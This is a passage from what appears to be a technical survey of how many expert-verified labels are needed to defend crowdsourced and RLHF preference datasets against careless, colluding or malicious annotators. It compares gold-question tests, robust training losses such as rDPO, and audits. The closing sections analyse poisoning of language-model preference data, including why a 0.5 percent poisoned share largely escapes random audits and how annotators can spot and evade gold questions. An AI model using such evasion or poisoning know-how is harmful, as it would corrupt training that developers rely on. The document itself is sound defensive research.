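Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi derive a minimum number of expert labels, n, but their formula gives implausible answers:

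n ≥ (b − a)u / (1 − au) × ln(1/δ), where u = 1 + (c − 1/2)(d − 1/2)

Here c is the average accuracy of the annotators, d is the average chance that an item gets a correct label, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. The expected error in judging the crowd is 1/u, and its smallest and largest possible values are a = 0.8 and b = 1.33.

At 95 percent confidence, the formula gives about 8 expert labels for an average crowd (c = 0.5). It gives 26 for a good crowd on easy data (c = d = 0.9) and only 4 for a bad crowd on easy data (c = 0.1, d = 0.9). The number grows without limit as c and d both approach 1.

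The problem is in the derivation, which starts from a standard result in learning theory that a learner needs at least (1/ε) × ln(1/δ) examples, where ε is the tolerated error. Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi replace ε with the error they expect to make, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the formula requires fewer labels when they expect to judge the crowd less accurately. It also leaves out the number of annotators, although each additional annotator is another person to misjudge. If everyone labels every item, as in their experiments, c and d both equal the overall share of correct labels, so they can't describe a bad crowd labeling easy data.

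Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average can stray by chance, gives a sounder estimate. Suppose an annotator's accuracy is above or below one half by a gap g. After n gold questions, the chance that their score falls on the wrong side of one half is at most

e^(−2ng²)

With M annotators, the chance of misjudging at least one is at most M times as large. To keep it below δ, each annotator must answer

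n ≥ ln(M/δ) / (2g²)

gold questions. The next table gives this number for δ = 0.05. An annotator who is wrong 82.5 percent of the time needs the same number as one who is right 82.5 percent of the time.

| Accuracy | 20 annotators | 1,000 annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | 25 |
| 82.5% | 29 | 47 |
| 65% | 134 | 221 |
| 60% | 300 | 496 |
| 55% | 1,199 | 1,981 |

The number of gold questions needed per person depends far more on the annotators' accuracy than on the size of the crowd. A crowd 50 times as large needs only about 65 percent more, while halving the gap between an annotator's accuracy and chance quadruples the requirement. A pure guesser has no gap, so no number of gold questions is enough. This does no harm if guessers get a weight close to zero, but it does in ELICE.

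These figures overestimate the number of questions needed, because Hoeffding's inequality covers every possible case. An exact calculation for 20 annotators gives 15 questions instead of 29 at 82.5 percent accuracy, and 85 instead of 134 at 65 percent.

ELICE doesn't have to judge every annotator correctly to produce accurate labels. With eight expert labels and 20 annotators, each either right 82.5 percent of the time or wrong 82.5 percent of the time, it would misjudge an average of 0.1 annotators and ignore 0.6. That leaves about 19, which is plenty for an accurate vote. This is why 8 expert labels were enough in the simulations, although the formula calls for 29.

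Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, cite a rule of thumb from earlier work on numerical estimates, such as guessing a product's price. Under this rule, the number of gold questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. Someone who labels 100 items would answer 10 gold questions, and an annotator would have to label about 840 items to answer 29.

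When annotators have answered only a few test questions, it may be better to rely on a few of them than to include everyone. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) simulated 31 workers who each labeled 1,000 two-answer items after answering 10 gold questions. The workers averaged about 53 percent accuracy but varied widely. Selecting fewer than ten of them based on their test results gave more accurate labels than hiring as many top scorers as the budget allowed. Longer tests improved all the methods because they gave better estimates of each worker's accuracy.

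### Choosing between groups of annotators

Testing each annotator in a large crowd takes many trusted labels if the tests have to differ from person to person. Fewer are needed if the crowd's answers are first used to narrow the possibilities to a few, and the trusted labels only to choose among them. In the simplest case there are two possibilities, and the trusted labels are used to decide whether to keep the output of Dawid-Skene or reverse it.

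In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar apply this idea to a much more hostile crowd. They assume that at least a known share α of the raters are reliable, where α may be well below half. The others may collude and may know exactly how the reliable raters behave. Each rater gives scores between 0 and 1 to some of the items, and the person running the project also rates a few. The goal is to find the best items, such as the top half.

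Reliable raters make independent mistakes but roughly agree on which items are better, so they should form one large group with similar ratings. If at least 30 percent of raters are reliable, at most three separate groups can be that large. The person running the project can compare each group's ratings with a few of their own and keep the group that matches best.

Some trusted ratings are needed when reliable raters are a minority. Adversaries could form a group that behaves exactly like the reliable one, with the same mix of high and low scores and the same rate of mistakes, but with the items shuffled. No one could then tell from the crowd's ratings alone which group was reliable.

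The number of trusted labels doesn't have to grow with the dataset, because they are only used to choose among a few candidates. Suppose one group's labels are right on 90 percent of items and another's on 50 percent. By Hoeffding's inequality, 38 trusted labels on random items are enough to pick the better group with 95 percent confidence, for a dataset of any size.

Finding the groups is harder because two raters in a large dataset seldom score the same items, so they usually can't be compared directly. The algorithm instead fills in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item, marking the items that each rater would probably put at the top. It chooses the table that best fits the actual ratings, with a limit on how much the rows can differ overall. The limit applies to the table's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, which is small when many rows are similar.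 The algorithm then finds the rows that agree best with the trusted ratings and averages them.

Each row can have only a fixed number of marked items. Without this limit, a spammer could gain influence by giving the highest score to half the items when only a tenth deserve it.

If β is the share of items to pick out and ε is the acceptable loss in their average quality, the proof requires on the order of

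1 / (βα³ε⁴) ratings from each rater

ln(1/(αβε)) / (βε²) trusted ratings

The first formula applies when there are as many raters as items. If there are ten times as many items as raters, each rater has to do ten times as much rating. The table shows these numbers when 40 percent of raters are reliable and the goal is to find the best half of the items. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the figures are rough.

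| Acceptable loss in quality | Trusted ratings | Ratings per rater, proved | Ratings per rater, hoped for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 160 | 20,000 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 780 | 310,000 | 230 |
| 0.05 | 3,700 | 5,000,000 | 920 |

The expert's workload is manageable, but each rater would need about 860 hours to give 310,000 ratings at ten seconds each. The last column uses a formula that Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar call tempting to hope for, based on results for a similar problem. They suspect that their own bound on the raters' work is too high, while their bound on trusted ratings is already close to the lowest possible.

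The trusted resource can also be an annotator. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, divide annotators into two groups by how often they agree with one another. Honest annotators' agreement rates follow a pattern that adversaries' rates generally do not. To decide which group is honest, the method needs either one annotator known to be trustworthy or the assumption that most annotators are honest.

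With one trusted annotator, honest annotators can be a small minority. For questions with two answers, the theory requires at least five honest annotators, so a crowd of 100 could in principle contain 95 adversaries. This assumes that the adversaries do not see the honest annotators' answers. It also assumes, as do other methods based on agreement rates, that annotators label many of the same items.

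### Removing annotators who contradict a trusted label

A learner can also use trusted labels to shrink the crowd until most of the remaining annotators are honest. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) presents a way to do this when training a classifier, even if most of the original annotators may be malicious. "Semi-verified" means that the learner can get a limited number of labels known to be correct.

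The method uses a trusted label only when too few workers agree on an answer. Suppose 30 percent of workers are honest and always right. If the workers who see each item include the same share of honest workers, malicious workers cast at most 70 percent of the votes, so any answer with more than 70 percent must have an honest worker's vote and be right. Because the mix of workers who see each item varies by chance, the method accepts the majority answer only if at least 92.5 percent of them agree.

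If agreement is lower, the method gets a trusted label for that item, removes every worker who got it wrong and starts again. Malicious workers therefore risk removal when they answer wrongly, and answering correctly to avoid it does no harm.

If honest workers always label correctly, each trusted label lowers 1/α by at least 1/8, where α is the share of workers who are honest. The method stops removing workers when α reaches 70 percent. Reaching that point takes at most 9 trusted labels if 40 percent of workers are honest at the start, 16 if 30 percent are, 29 if 20 percent are, and 69 if 10 percent are. These limits don't depend on the number of items in the dataset.

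Even with a few trusted labels, the proof requires about 100 workers per item when there are 10,000 items and 30 percent of the workers are honest.

The method also requires honest workers to be nearly perfect, because it removes anyone who makes a single mistake on a trusted item. Zeng and Shen only slightly relax an earlier requirement that honest workers never err. Honest workers must have an error rate below α/16 on every item, where α is the honest fraction of the crowd. If 30 percent of the crowd is honest, those workers have to be right more than 98 percent of the time. The good annotators in the ELICE simulations were right 82.5 percent of the time on average, so they would not meet this requirement.

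Zeng and Shen mention an experiment in which over 60 percent of people wrongly agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, to show why an honest majority is not a safe assumption. Under their theory, everyone misled by such a question must count as malicious. If different questions mislead different people, few workers will count as honest.

### When annotators recognize the test

Gold questions measure accuracy on ordinary items only if annotators treat both the same way. The standard objection is that annotators may learn to recognize the gold questions. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that workers can identify them together if a large batch contains only a few.

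Annotators who collude can sometimes identify gold questions very easily. Suppose a project has 10,000 ordinary items and 50 gold questions that everyone answers. Two annotators who each label 150 random ordinary items will have about two of those in common, along with all 50 gold questions, so about 96 percent of the items they share are gold. By comparing their items, they can find the shared ones, answer those correctly, and label the rest however they like.

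Other annotators label the first few tasks accurately and the remaining ones at random, as Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) mention in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*. An entrance test would not catch them. Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi add that one person may use several accounts, or several people may share one, so the person who passes the test may not be the one who does the work.

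A partial remedy is to spread the gold questions throughout the work and draw them from a large pool. The pool is expensive if experts have to write every question. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite work on "programmatic gold," which generates more gold questions automatically without raising costs. Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi note that automatic generation may be impossible for many datasets.

Gold questions also work better when they look like ordinary questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* reports an experiment in which 90 people on Prolific judged preference pairs. Some gold questions were ordinary pairs with a clear answer, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option." The researchers compared people who passed every gold question with those who failed at least one. The difference in accuracy on the other questions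 was larger when the gold questions were ordinary pairs, so these were better at identifying careful annotators. The paper recommends using between a few tens and a hundred of them.

Even perfectly disguised gold questions work less well when annotators know that their pay depends on them. An annotator who expects a bonus for passing can save effort by working just hard enough to probably pass, so they stay close to the pass mark however long the test is. If effort were fixed, the variance of the pass-or-fail result would shrink exponentially with the number of gold questions n. The paper proves that when annotators adjust their effort, the variance shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), even under the best payment scheme. At that rate, going from 25 gold questions to 100 reduces the variance by a factor of about 2.4.

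A more reliable defense is to wait until the annotators have finished before choosing which items the expert will check, so that they cannot treat those items differently. Both ELICE and the method in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* allow this. The drawback is that nobody notices bad annotators until they have done their work and probably been paid.

Checking afterwards also takes many more trusted labels if the aim is to judge every individual. Suppose 1,000 annotators each label 200 items and each item gets five labels, so there are 40,000 items. By the earlier formula, annotators who are either right or wrong 82.5 percent of the time need 47 test items each. If everyone answers the same 47 gold questions, an expert has to label only those. If the expert checks random items afterwards, each item tests just five people, so the same precision takes about 9,400 trusted labels, almost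 a quarter of the dataset. Choosing between a few groups takes far fewer because every trusted label tests all the groups at once.

Experts can save some effort by choosing which answers to check. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe a method for finding the answers that would, if verified, help most to correct the labels and expose faulty workers. But saboteurs could again exploit the choice if it were predictable.

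When annotators have misunderstood the task, showing them the gold questions works better than hiding them. Hettiachchi and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers draw boxes around faces in photographs and tested five ways to improve their work, including bonuses and higher pay for harder images. Only "visible gold" helped, which showed workers their results on gold questions as they worked. An improved version, with warnings and bonuses tied to those results, raised the accuracy of the boxes by about 7 percent. Similar feedback could quickly correct someone who had swapped two answers, though it would also show a saboteur which questions to answer honestly.

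Gold questions need certain answers, so they mostly test the clearer items. Even when disguised, they miss a saboteur who lies only about the doubtful ones. If a fifth of the items are doubtful, this person gets a perfect score on the gold questions and full weight in the vote, including on the fifth they answer wrongly.

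## How much trusted data preference datasets would need

The number of trusted labels a preference dataset needs ranges from about 60 to more than half the size of the dataset, depending on how the developers use them. The comparisons below use a hypothetical dataset of 160,000 pairs, about the size of Anthropic's, in which 100 annotators each labeled 1,600 pairs and every pair has one label. The figures for this dataset are calculated, not measured. Unless stated otherwise, they assume that trusted labels are always right and that annotators' mistakes do not depend on the content of the pairs.

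| Use | Trusted labels | What they achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Testing every annotator on the same gold pairs | 61 to 225 | show who reverses their answers |
| Testing a finished reward model | 100 to 600 | show whether it ranks responses backwards |
| Estimating the flip rate | about 1,000 | give it to within 3 percentage points |
| Training on trusted labels alone | 1,600 to 25,600 | match the other labels if 45 to 30 percent of those are wrong |
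| Mixing trusted labels into the training data | 16,000 | raise the reversal threshold from 50 to 55.6 percent |
| Checking random pairs for targeted poisoning | about 82,000 | reveal a poisoned share of 0.5 percent |

### Mixing trusted labels into the training data

Adding trusted labels to the training data is the most obvious use and one of the least efficient. Suppose honest annotators are always right and malicious ones always wrong. If trusted labels replace a share s of the crowd's labels, the reversal threshold among the remaining labels becomes

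f* = 1 / (2(1 − s))

The last column of the next table gives the threshold if honest annotators are right only 75 percent of the time and malicious ones are still always wrong.

| Trusted share | Trusted labels | Threshold, perfect honest annotators | Threshold, honest annotators 75% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 1% | 1,600 | 50.5% | 34% |
| 10% | 16,000 | 55.6% | 41% |
| 20% | 32,000 | 62.5% | 50% |

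Replacing 1 percent of the labels with expert labels raises the share of malicious annotators needed to reverse the result by half a percentage point, which is less than one person in a crowd of 100. Replacing 20 percent requires 32,000 expert labels, and 63 malicious annotators out of 100 could still reverse the result.

Developers can raise the threshold without collecting more trusted labels by giving the ones they have extra weight. If each trusted label counts w times and honest annotators make no mistakes, the threshold is 1/2 + ws/(2(1 − s)). With 1,600 trusted labels that count ten times each, it is 55 percent. If they count 99 times each, they outweigh the whole crowd, but any mistake among them also counts 99 times. On subjects that no trusted pair covers, the crowd's labels still determine the result, whatever the weight.

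Wu, Shen and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues flipped preference labels without mixing in trusted ones, so their results do not test this formula. A direct test would replace varying shares of a heavily corrupted dataset with trusted labels, retrain the reward model each time and find the share at which its accuracy crosses 50 percent.

### Testing whether a finished reward model is backwards

Developers can undo a complete reversal with a few hundred trusted pairs if they keep the pairs out of training and test the reward model on them. If the model ranks fewer than half of the pairs correctly, the developers change the sign of its rewards. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 100 pairs are enough to distinguish an accuracy of 62 percent from one of 38 percent with 95 percent confidence. Wu's smaller reward model had these accuracies at flip rates of 30 and 70 percent, as reported earlier.

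The test needs more trusted pairs when the share of wrong labels is close to the threshold. In the pattern fitted to Wu's results, accuracy is about 55 percent when 45 percent of labels are wrong, and distinguishing 55 percent accuracy from 45 percent takes about 600 trusted pairs.

Developers who reverse the rewards also assume that the reward model is backwards on every subject. If malicious annotators reversed the labels on only some subjects, the developers would have to test each subject separately. With 20 subjects, and a model accuracy of either 62 or 38 percent on each, they would need about 210 trusted pairs per subject, or 4,200 in all. DPO has no separate reward model to reverse, so they would have to swap the labels and train again.

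### Testing annotators

Dataset builders can use gold questions to find malicious annotators before training begins. For 100 annotators and a 5 percent chance of misjudging any of them, the formula in the previous section gives 61 gold pairs per annotator if honest annotators are right 75 percent of the time. It gives 225 if they match the gold answer only 63 percent of the time, which is how often Anthropic's workers agreed with its researchers. The higher number is more realistic when the gold answer is a single expert's opinion, because experts make mistakes.

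All annotators can answer the same gold pairs, so experts need to label only 61 or 225 pairs. Annotators would do most of the extra work, giving 6,100 or 22,500 additional answers, equal to 4 or 14 percent of the dataset.

Once the developers know which annotators reverse their answers, they can reverse those answers back. If these annotators are consistent, the threshold no longer applies. Even if 90 of the 100 were malicious, the corrected labels would be as accurate as those of honest annotators.

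Developers need far fewer gold pairs if they can tolerate misjudging a few annotators. If honest annotators match the gold answers 75 percent of the time, developers using 11 gold pairs would misjudge about three annotators out of 100, which would raise the flip rate from 25 to about 27 percent. If honest annotators match only 63 percent of the time, developers would need about 51 gold pairs to misjudge that few.

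This method requires a record of who supplied each label. A company that runs its own labeling has that record, but users of a public dataset such as HelpSteer2 cannot apply the method because the dataset does not identify its annotators. The method also works best when developers plan it in advance. If they start checking after the labeling is done, each trusted label tests only one annotator, because every pair has a single label. Experts would then have to label 6,100 or 22,500 pairs instead of 61 or 225.

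Companies usually want to detect annotators who guess on some pairs, as well as those who reverse answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, study how many labels an expert must check to tell annotators who sometimes guess from those who judge every pair carefully. They derive a lower limit on the error of any such test, even one that uses the true probability of each preference, and evaluate it on four datasets. On three, reducing the error to a reasonable level takes 100 to 500 checks per annotator, because most pairs are close calls. On the fourth, it takes far fewer because most preferences are clear.

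In the example dataset, 100 to 500 checks per annotator would require 10,000 to 50,000 expert labels. Liu and colleagues consider this infeasible. They add that a company able to pay for it could hire the experts to label the data directly, but would then have to assess the experts.

They propose having annotators label some pairs twice. If someone judges a share η of pairs carefully and guesses on the rest, their two answers agree with probability

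1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ allows for careful annotators who change their minds. The corresponding formula for agreement with an expert is 1/2 + cη/2, where c measures how strongly a careful annotator and the expert share the same preferences. If a careful annotator repeats their own answer 95 percent of the time (δ = 0.1) but matches the expert only 63 percent of the time (c = 0.26), estimating η to the same precision takes about 12 times as many expert checks as repeated pairs.

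Liu and colleagues' model includes careless annotators but no malicious ones. Showing annotators the same pair more than once identifies those who guess, without trusted labels. Annotators who consistently invert their preferences pass this check, so finding them still takes a modest number of gold pairs.

How annotators are paid also affects how much a company gains from each check. Liu and colleagues compare the company's payoff with what it would earn if it could observe quality perfectly. With a bonus for reaching a pass mark, the shortfall shrinks at the slow rate described earlier for gold questions. With pay proportional to the average score, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checked labels, so going from 25 checks to 100 reduces it by a factor of four. They prove that no other payment scheme improves on this rate. These results apply to annotators who want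 to save effort, whose incentives differ from those of someone who wants the labels to be wrong.

Developers probably can't replace such tests by recruiting certain kinds of people. Ghafouri and colleagues found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioral variables explained little or none of the difference in annotators' consistency.

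### Training on trusted labels alone

By the flip-rate formula, N pairs with flip rate e carry roughly as much information as N(1 − 2e)² clean pairs. At a high enough flip rate, a small trusted dataset therefore carries more information than the crowd's entire dataset. The flip rates in the first three rows below span the range estimated earlier for real preference datasets.

| Flip rate | Clean pairs worth as much as the 160,000 | Share of the dataset |
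|---|---|---|
| 13% | 87,600 | 55% |
| 25% | 40,000 | 25% |
| 37% | 10,800 | 7% |
| 40% | 6,400 | 4% |
| 45% | 1,600 | 1% |

At a flip rate of 30 percent, the number is 25,600. It drops to about 5,500 for pairs on which honest annotators agree 95 percent of the time, because flips remove more information from those pairs.

Developers can keep the crowd's labels and add trusted ones, and with suitable weights, the information in the two sets adds up. At a flip rate of 30 percent, 25,600 trusted labels would double the total information, which by the pattern in Wu's results raises accuracy by about 1.7 percentage points. At 45 percent, 1,600 trusted labels would have the same effect, and 6,400 would raise accuracy by about 4 points. Trusted training data is therefore a good investment when a dataset is near collapse, but not when it is in fairly good condition.

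This calculation does not account for the narrower range of subjects in a small trusted set. Experts who label 1,600 pairs cannot cover as many subjects as a crowd that labels 160,000, so a model trained only on the experts' labels may do badly on prompts unlike the ones the experts saw.

### Correcting the training loss for a known flip rate

Trusted labels can also provide a single number, the flip rate, that developers then use to correct training on the crowd's labels. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) propose such a correction, called robust DPO or rDPO. If L(label) is the ordinary DPO loss for a label and e is the flip rate, the corrected loss is

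[(1 − e) × L(recorded label) − e × L(opposite label)] / (1 − 2e)

The subtraction cancels the effect of flips on average. Suppose the loss is A for the correct label of a pair and B for the wrong one. With probability 1 − e the record is correct and the numerator is (1 − e)A − eB. With probability e it is wrong and the numerator is (1 − e)B − eA. When the two numerators are weighted by their probabilities and added, the B terms cancel, leaving (1 − 2e)A. Dividing by 1 − 2e gives A, the loss on the clean label.

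The division also amplifies noise. At a flip rate of 25 percent, the recorded label has a weight of 1.5 and the opposite label has a weight of −0.5. At 45 percent, the weights are 5.5 and −4.5. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. rDPO therefore doesn't avoid the loss of information shown in the previous table.

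They tested the method by training GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews from 10,000 pairs with 40 percent of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier supplied the correct labels and scored the results. Ordinary DPO scored 0.99 with clean labels and 0.88 with flipped ones, while rDPO scored 0.99 despite the flips. For RLHF with a separate reward model, the same correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94. At this flip rate, 10,000 pairs carry only as much information as 400 clean ones, but that is apparently enough to learn a single quality such as positive sentiment.

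The gain was smaller on Anthropic's data, where the pairs differ in many ways. Training improved Llama 2's win rate by 46 percent with DPO and by 51 percent with rDPO, run with an assumed flip rate of 10 percent.

The correction works less well if a network memorizes individual pairs. In ordinary DPO, a pair has less influence once the model is confident in its label. Robust DPO adds e/(1 − 2e) to the strength of each update, where e is the flip rate, however confident the model becomes. At a flip rate of 40 percent this adds 2, while the ordinary strength is at most 1. These extra updates cancel only among pairs that share features, so a network that treats every pair separately would keep widening the margin in favor of the recorded label, even on flipped pairs.

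Other tests of rDPO give mixed results. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, it was the best method against random flips and the worst against a deliberate attack. A method called rDPO also did badly in the comparison by Cho and colleagues described earlier, but they cite a paper by Park and others for it, so that result may not apply to Chowdhury and colleagues' method.

Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the flip rate is known. In practice, they choose it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on pairs held out of training. The held-out labels need to be trustworthy. If they contain the same flips as the training data, a model that reproduces those flips has the lowest ordinary loss, so with enough data the procedure favors no correction.

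Underestimating the flip rate leaves part of the problem in place. If the true rate is e and the developers assume a lower rate ê, training behaves as if the labels had a flip rate of

(e − ê) / (1 − 2ê)

If the true rate is 40 percent and the developers assume 25 percent, the effective rate is still 30 percent. If they assume 10 percent, it is 37.5 percent. Overestimating the rate makes the model too confident. If the true rate is 25 percent and the developers assume 40 percent, the model learns a 60 percent preference as a 75 percent one. For a 75 percent preference, no finite margin minimizes the corrected loss.

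With unlimited data, neither mistake changes which response ranks higher, as long as the true and assumed rates of wrong labels are both below one half. The correction therefore does not change the error rate at which rankings reverse. If 60 percent of the labels are wrong and the developers assume 40 percent are, the model assigns a probability of 1 to the wrong response on pairs where honest annotators are unanimous.

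An expert who checks about 1,000 random pairs can estimate a flip rate of 40 percent to within 3 percentage points. That precision is less useful when the flip rate e is near 50 percent, because the correction divides by 1 − 2e. If the estimate is 25 percent, give or take 3 points, the factor 1/(1 − 2e) is between 1.8 and 2.3. If it is 45 percent with the same uncertainty, the factor is between 6 and 25.

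The expert's own mistakes inflate the estimated flip rate. If the expert and the annotators are each wrong on a quarter of the pairs, they disagree on 37.5 percent of them. Developers who took this as the flip rate would divide by 0.25 instead of 0.5. They can avoid this by having several experts judge each pair, though this costs more.

### Methods that use no trusted labels

Several methods try to resist flipped labels without any clean data. The simplest changes the shape of the loss. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses for which the loss on a label and the loss on its opposite always add up to the same constant K. If ℓ is the loss on the correct label, the average loss with flips is

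(1 − e)ℓ + e(K − ℓ) = (1 − 2e)ℓ + eK

Flips thus multiply the loss by 1 − 2e and add a constant. As long as e is below one half, the same model still minimizes the loss, and the developers don't need to know e. When e is above one half, 1 − 2e is negative and the best model ranks everything backwards. Nishimori and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to error rates below 50 percent.

Two other methods try to identify the wrong labels. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats them as rare outliers. Its method, R³M, adds a separate correction to each pair's reward margin, with a penalty λ that keeps most corrections at zero. A correction becomes active only when the model gives the recorded label a probability below 1 − λ, and then limits that pair's influence on training to λ. In ordinary training, the influence approaches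 1 as the model becomes more certain that the label is wrong.

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) proposes Hölder-DPO, which multiplies each pair's influence by the probability the model gives the recorded label, raised to a power γ that is normally 2. If that probability is 10 percent, the pair's influence falls from 0.9 to 0.009. The method also estimates the flip rate by assuming that a correctly trained model would give flipped labels almost no probability.

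Both methods improved training in the papers that introduced them. Adding R³M to DPO raised the win rate over the starting model from 59.9 to 64.1 percent on Anthropic's data and from 57.7 to 62.1 percent on a dataset of summaries. Each figure comes from 800 prompts, so the gains are only moderately larger than chance could produce. In a test with two larger models and 40 percent of labels flipped, Hölder-DPO had the highest win rates, 63 and 65 percent, compared with 58 and 60 percent for DPO.

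In Anthropic's dialogue data, R³M flagged 1.2 percent of the pairs as wrongly labeled, while Hölder-DPO estimated about 25 percent. The larger figure fits the estimates from agreement rates and from the reward models of Wang, Zheng and colleagues, but neither method measures the flip rate directly. The share that R³M flags depends on λ, which Bukharin and colleagues tune. R³M's theory also covers only datasets where the share of wrong labels shrinks as the dataset grows, so it doesn't cover a constant 25 percent.

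Hölder-DPO's estimate of the share of wrong labels depends on γ. Fujisawa and colleagues flipped known shares of the labels in the movie-review task. The estimates were accurate up to a flip rate of about 20 percent, but when 40 percent of labels were flipped, the estimate was only 24 percent. At that same rate, setting γ to 4, 6 and 8 gave estimates of 31, 41 and 44 percent, so a developer would need to know the true rate to choose the right γ. The estimates were nearly exact on a version of Anthropic's data in which GPT-4 had rewritten the preferred responses, but wrong labels are easier to spot when the better response stands out.

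A small number of trusted labels could settle such a disagreement. A reliable expert who checked 50 random pairs would expect to find about 12 wrong labels if the flip rate were 25 percent, and fewer than one if it were 1.2 percent. If the expert were wrong on a quarter of pairs, about 90 checks would be enough, provided the developers knew that error rate.

Other methods use a model's judgments to correct or filter its own training data or another model's. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trains two reward models that review each other's choice of training pairs, and reports gains of up to 9.94 points on RewardBench with 40 percent noise. Cho and colleagues' PLC-DPO method classifies each pair as correct, flipped or tied according to how strongly the model being trained agrees with the pair's label.

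Xu and colleagues estimate the probability that each pair's label is flipped, using the lengths of the two responses, how well the language model predicts them, and the rewards the model implies. Unlike a single flip rate, this can account for mistakes that depend on content. When the estimated probability exceeds one half, training can reverse that pair's label. The flip model has only seven parameters, so one could probably fit it directly to a trusted set. Xu and colleagues instead fit it to the untrusted labels, after an initial period in which the language model learns the general pattern.

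All of these methods, like those for crowd labels, rely on that general pattern being mostly right. They can make training more accurate when a dataset is below the threshold, but they cannot show that a dataset has crossed it.

### Auditing for targeted poisoning

Targeted poisoning is much harder to find with random checks. If an attacker has poisoned 800 pairs (0.5 percent) in the example dataset, an expert who checks about 600 pairs at random has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one poisoned pair, but probably would not recognize it. If experts ordinarily disagree with a quarter of the labels, those 600 checks produce about 150 disagreements, of which three involve poisoned pairs.

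Instead, the developers would have to notice that the overall disagreement rate is too high. If experts always disagree with poisoned labels, the rate rises only from 25 to 25.4 percent. The next table shows how many checks it takes to detect such a rise with 80 percent probability and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, assuming the developers know the ordinary rate exactly.

| Poisoned share | Checks for a 95% chance of seeing one poisoned pair | Checks to detect the rise in disagreement |
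|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 600 | about 82,000 |
| 1% | about 300 | about 21,000 |
| 5% | about 60 | about 850 |

A random audit is practical when 5 percent of the preference data is poisoned, the share Rando and Tramèr needed to corrupt a language model through RLHF. Experts would have to check more than half the dataset if the share were 0.5 percent, which was enough to corrupt a model through DPO when the pairs were carefully chosen.

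Grouping the checks by annotator greatly reduces the number needed if one person supplied all 800 poisoned pairs. Half of that person's 1,600 labels would be poisoned, and experts would disagree with about 62 percent of all that person's labels. Detecting this would take about 24 checks per annotator, or 2,400 in all. If two people split the 800 pairs, it would take about 97 checks per annotator, or 9,700 in all. If ten people split them, detecting any one person would take about 2,300 checks, more than the number of labels each person supplied.

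Developers could also focus the checks on the pairs most likely to do harm, for example those that score highest on the measure Trim-K uses to remove influential pairs. But against the most damaging attack that Yang and colleagues tested, checking these pairs would have found wrong labels only 1.4 times as fast as checking at random.

Experts may need to check fewer pairs if they record only flagrant choices, such as preferring instructions for a crime to a refusal. Such a choice is more suspicious than a disagreement about which of two harmless answers is clearer. If honest annotators made flagrant choices on 1 percent of pairs, a poisoned share of 0.5 percent would raise the rate to about 1.5 percent. Detecting that increase would take about 2,900 random checks instead of 82,000. The reduction depends on how rarely honest annotators make flagrant choices, which developers would have to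 measure on data they already trust. This method would not detect an attacker whose goal looks like a matter of taste, such as longer answers or favorable mentions of a company.
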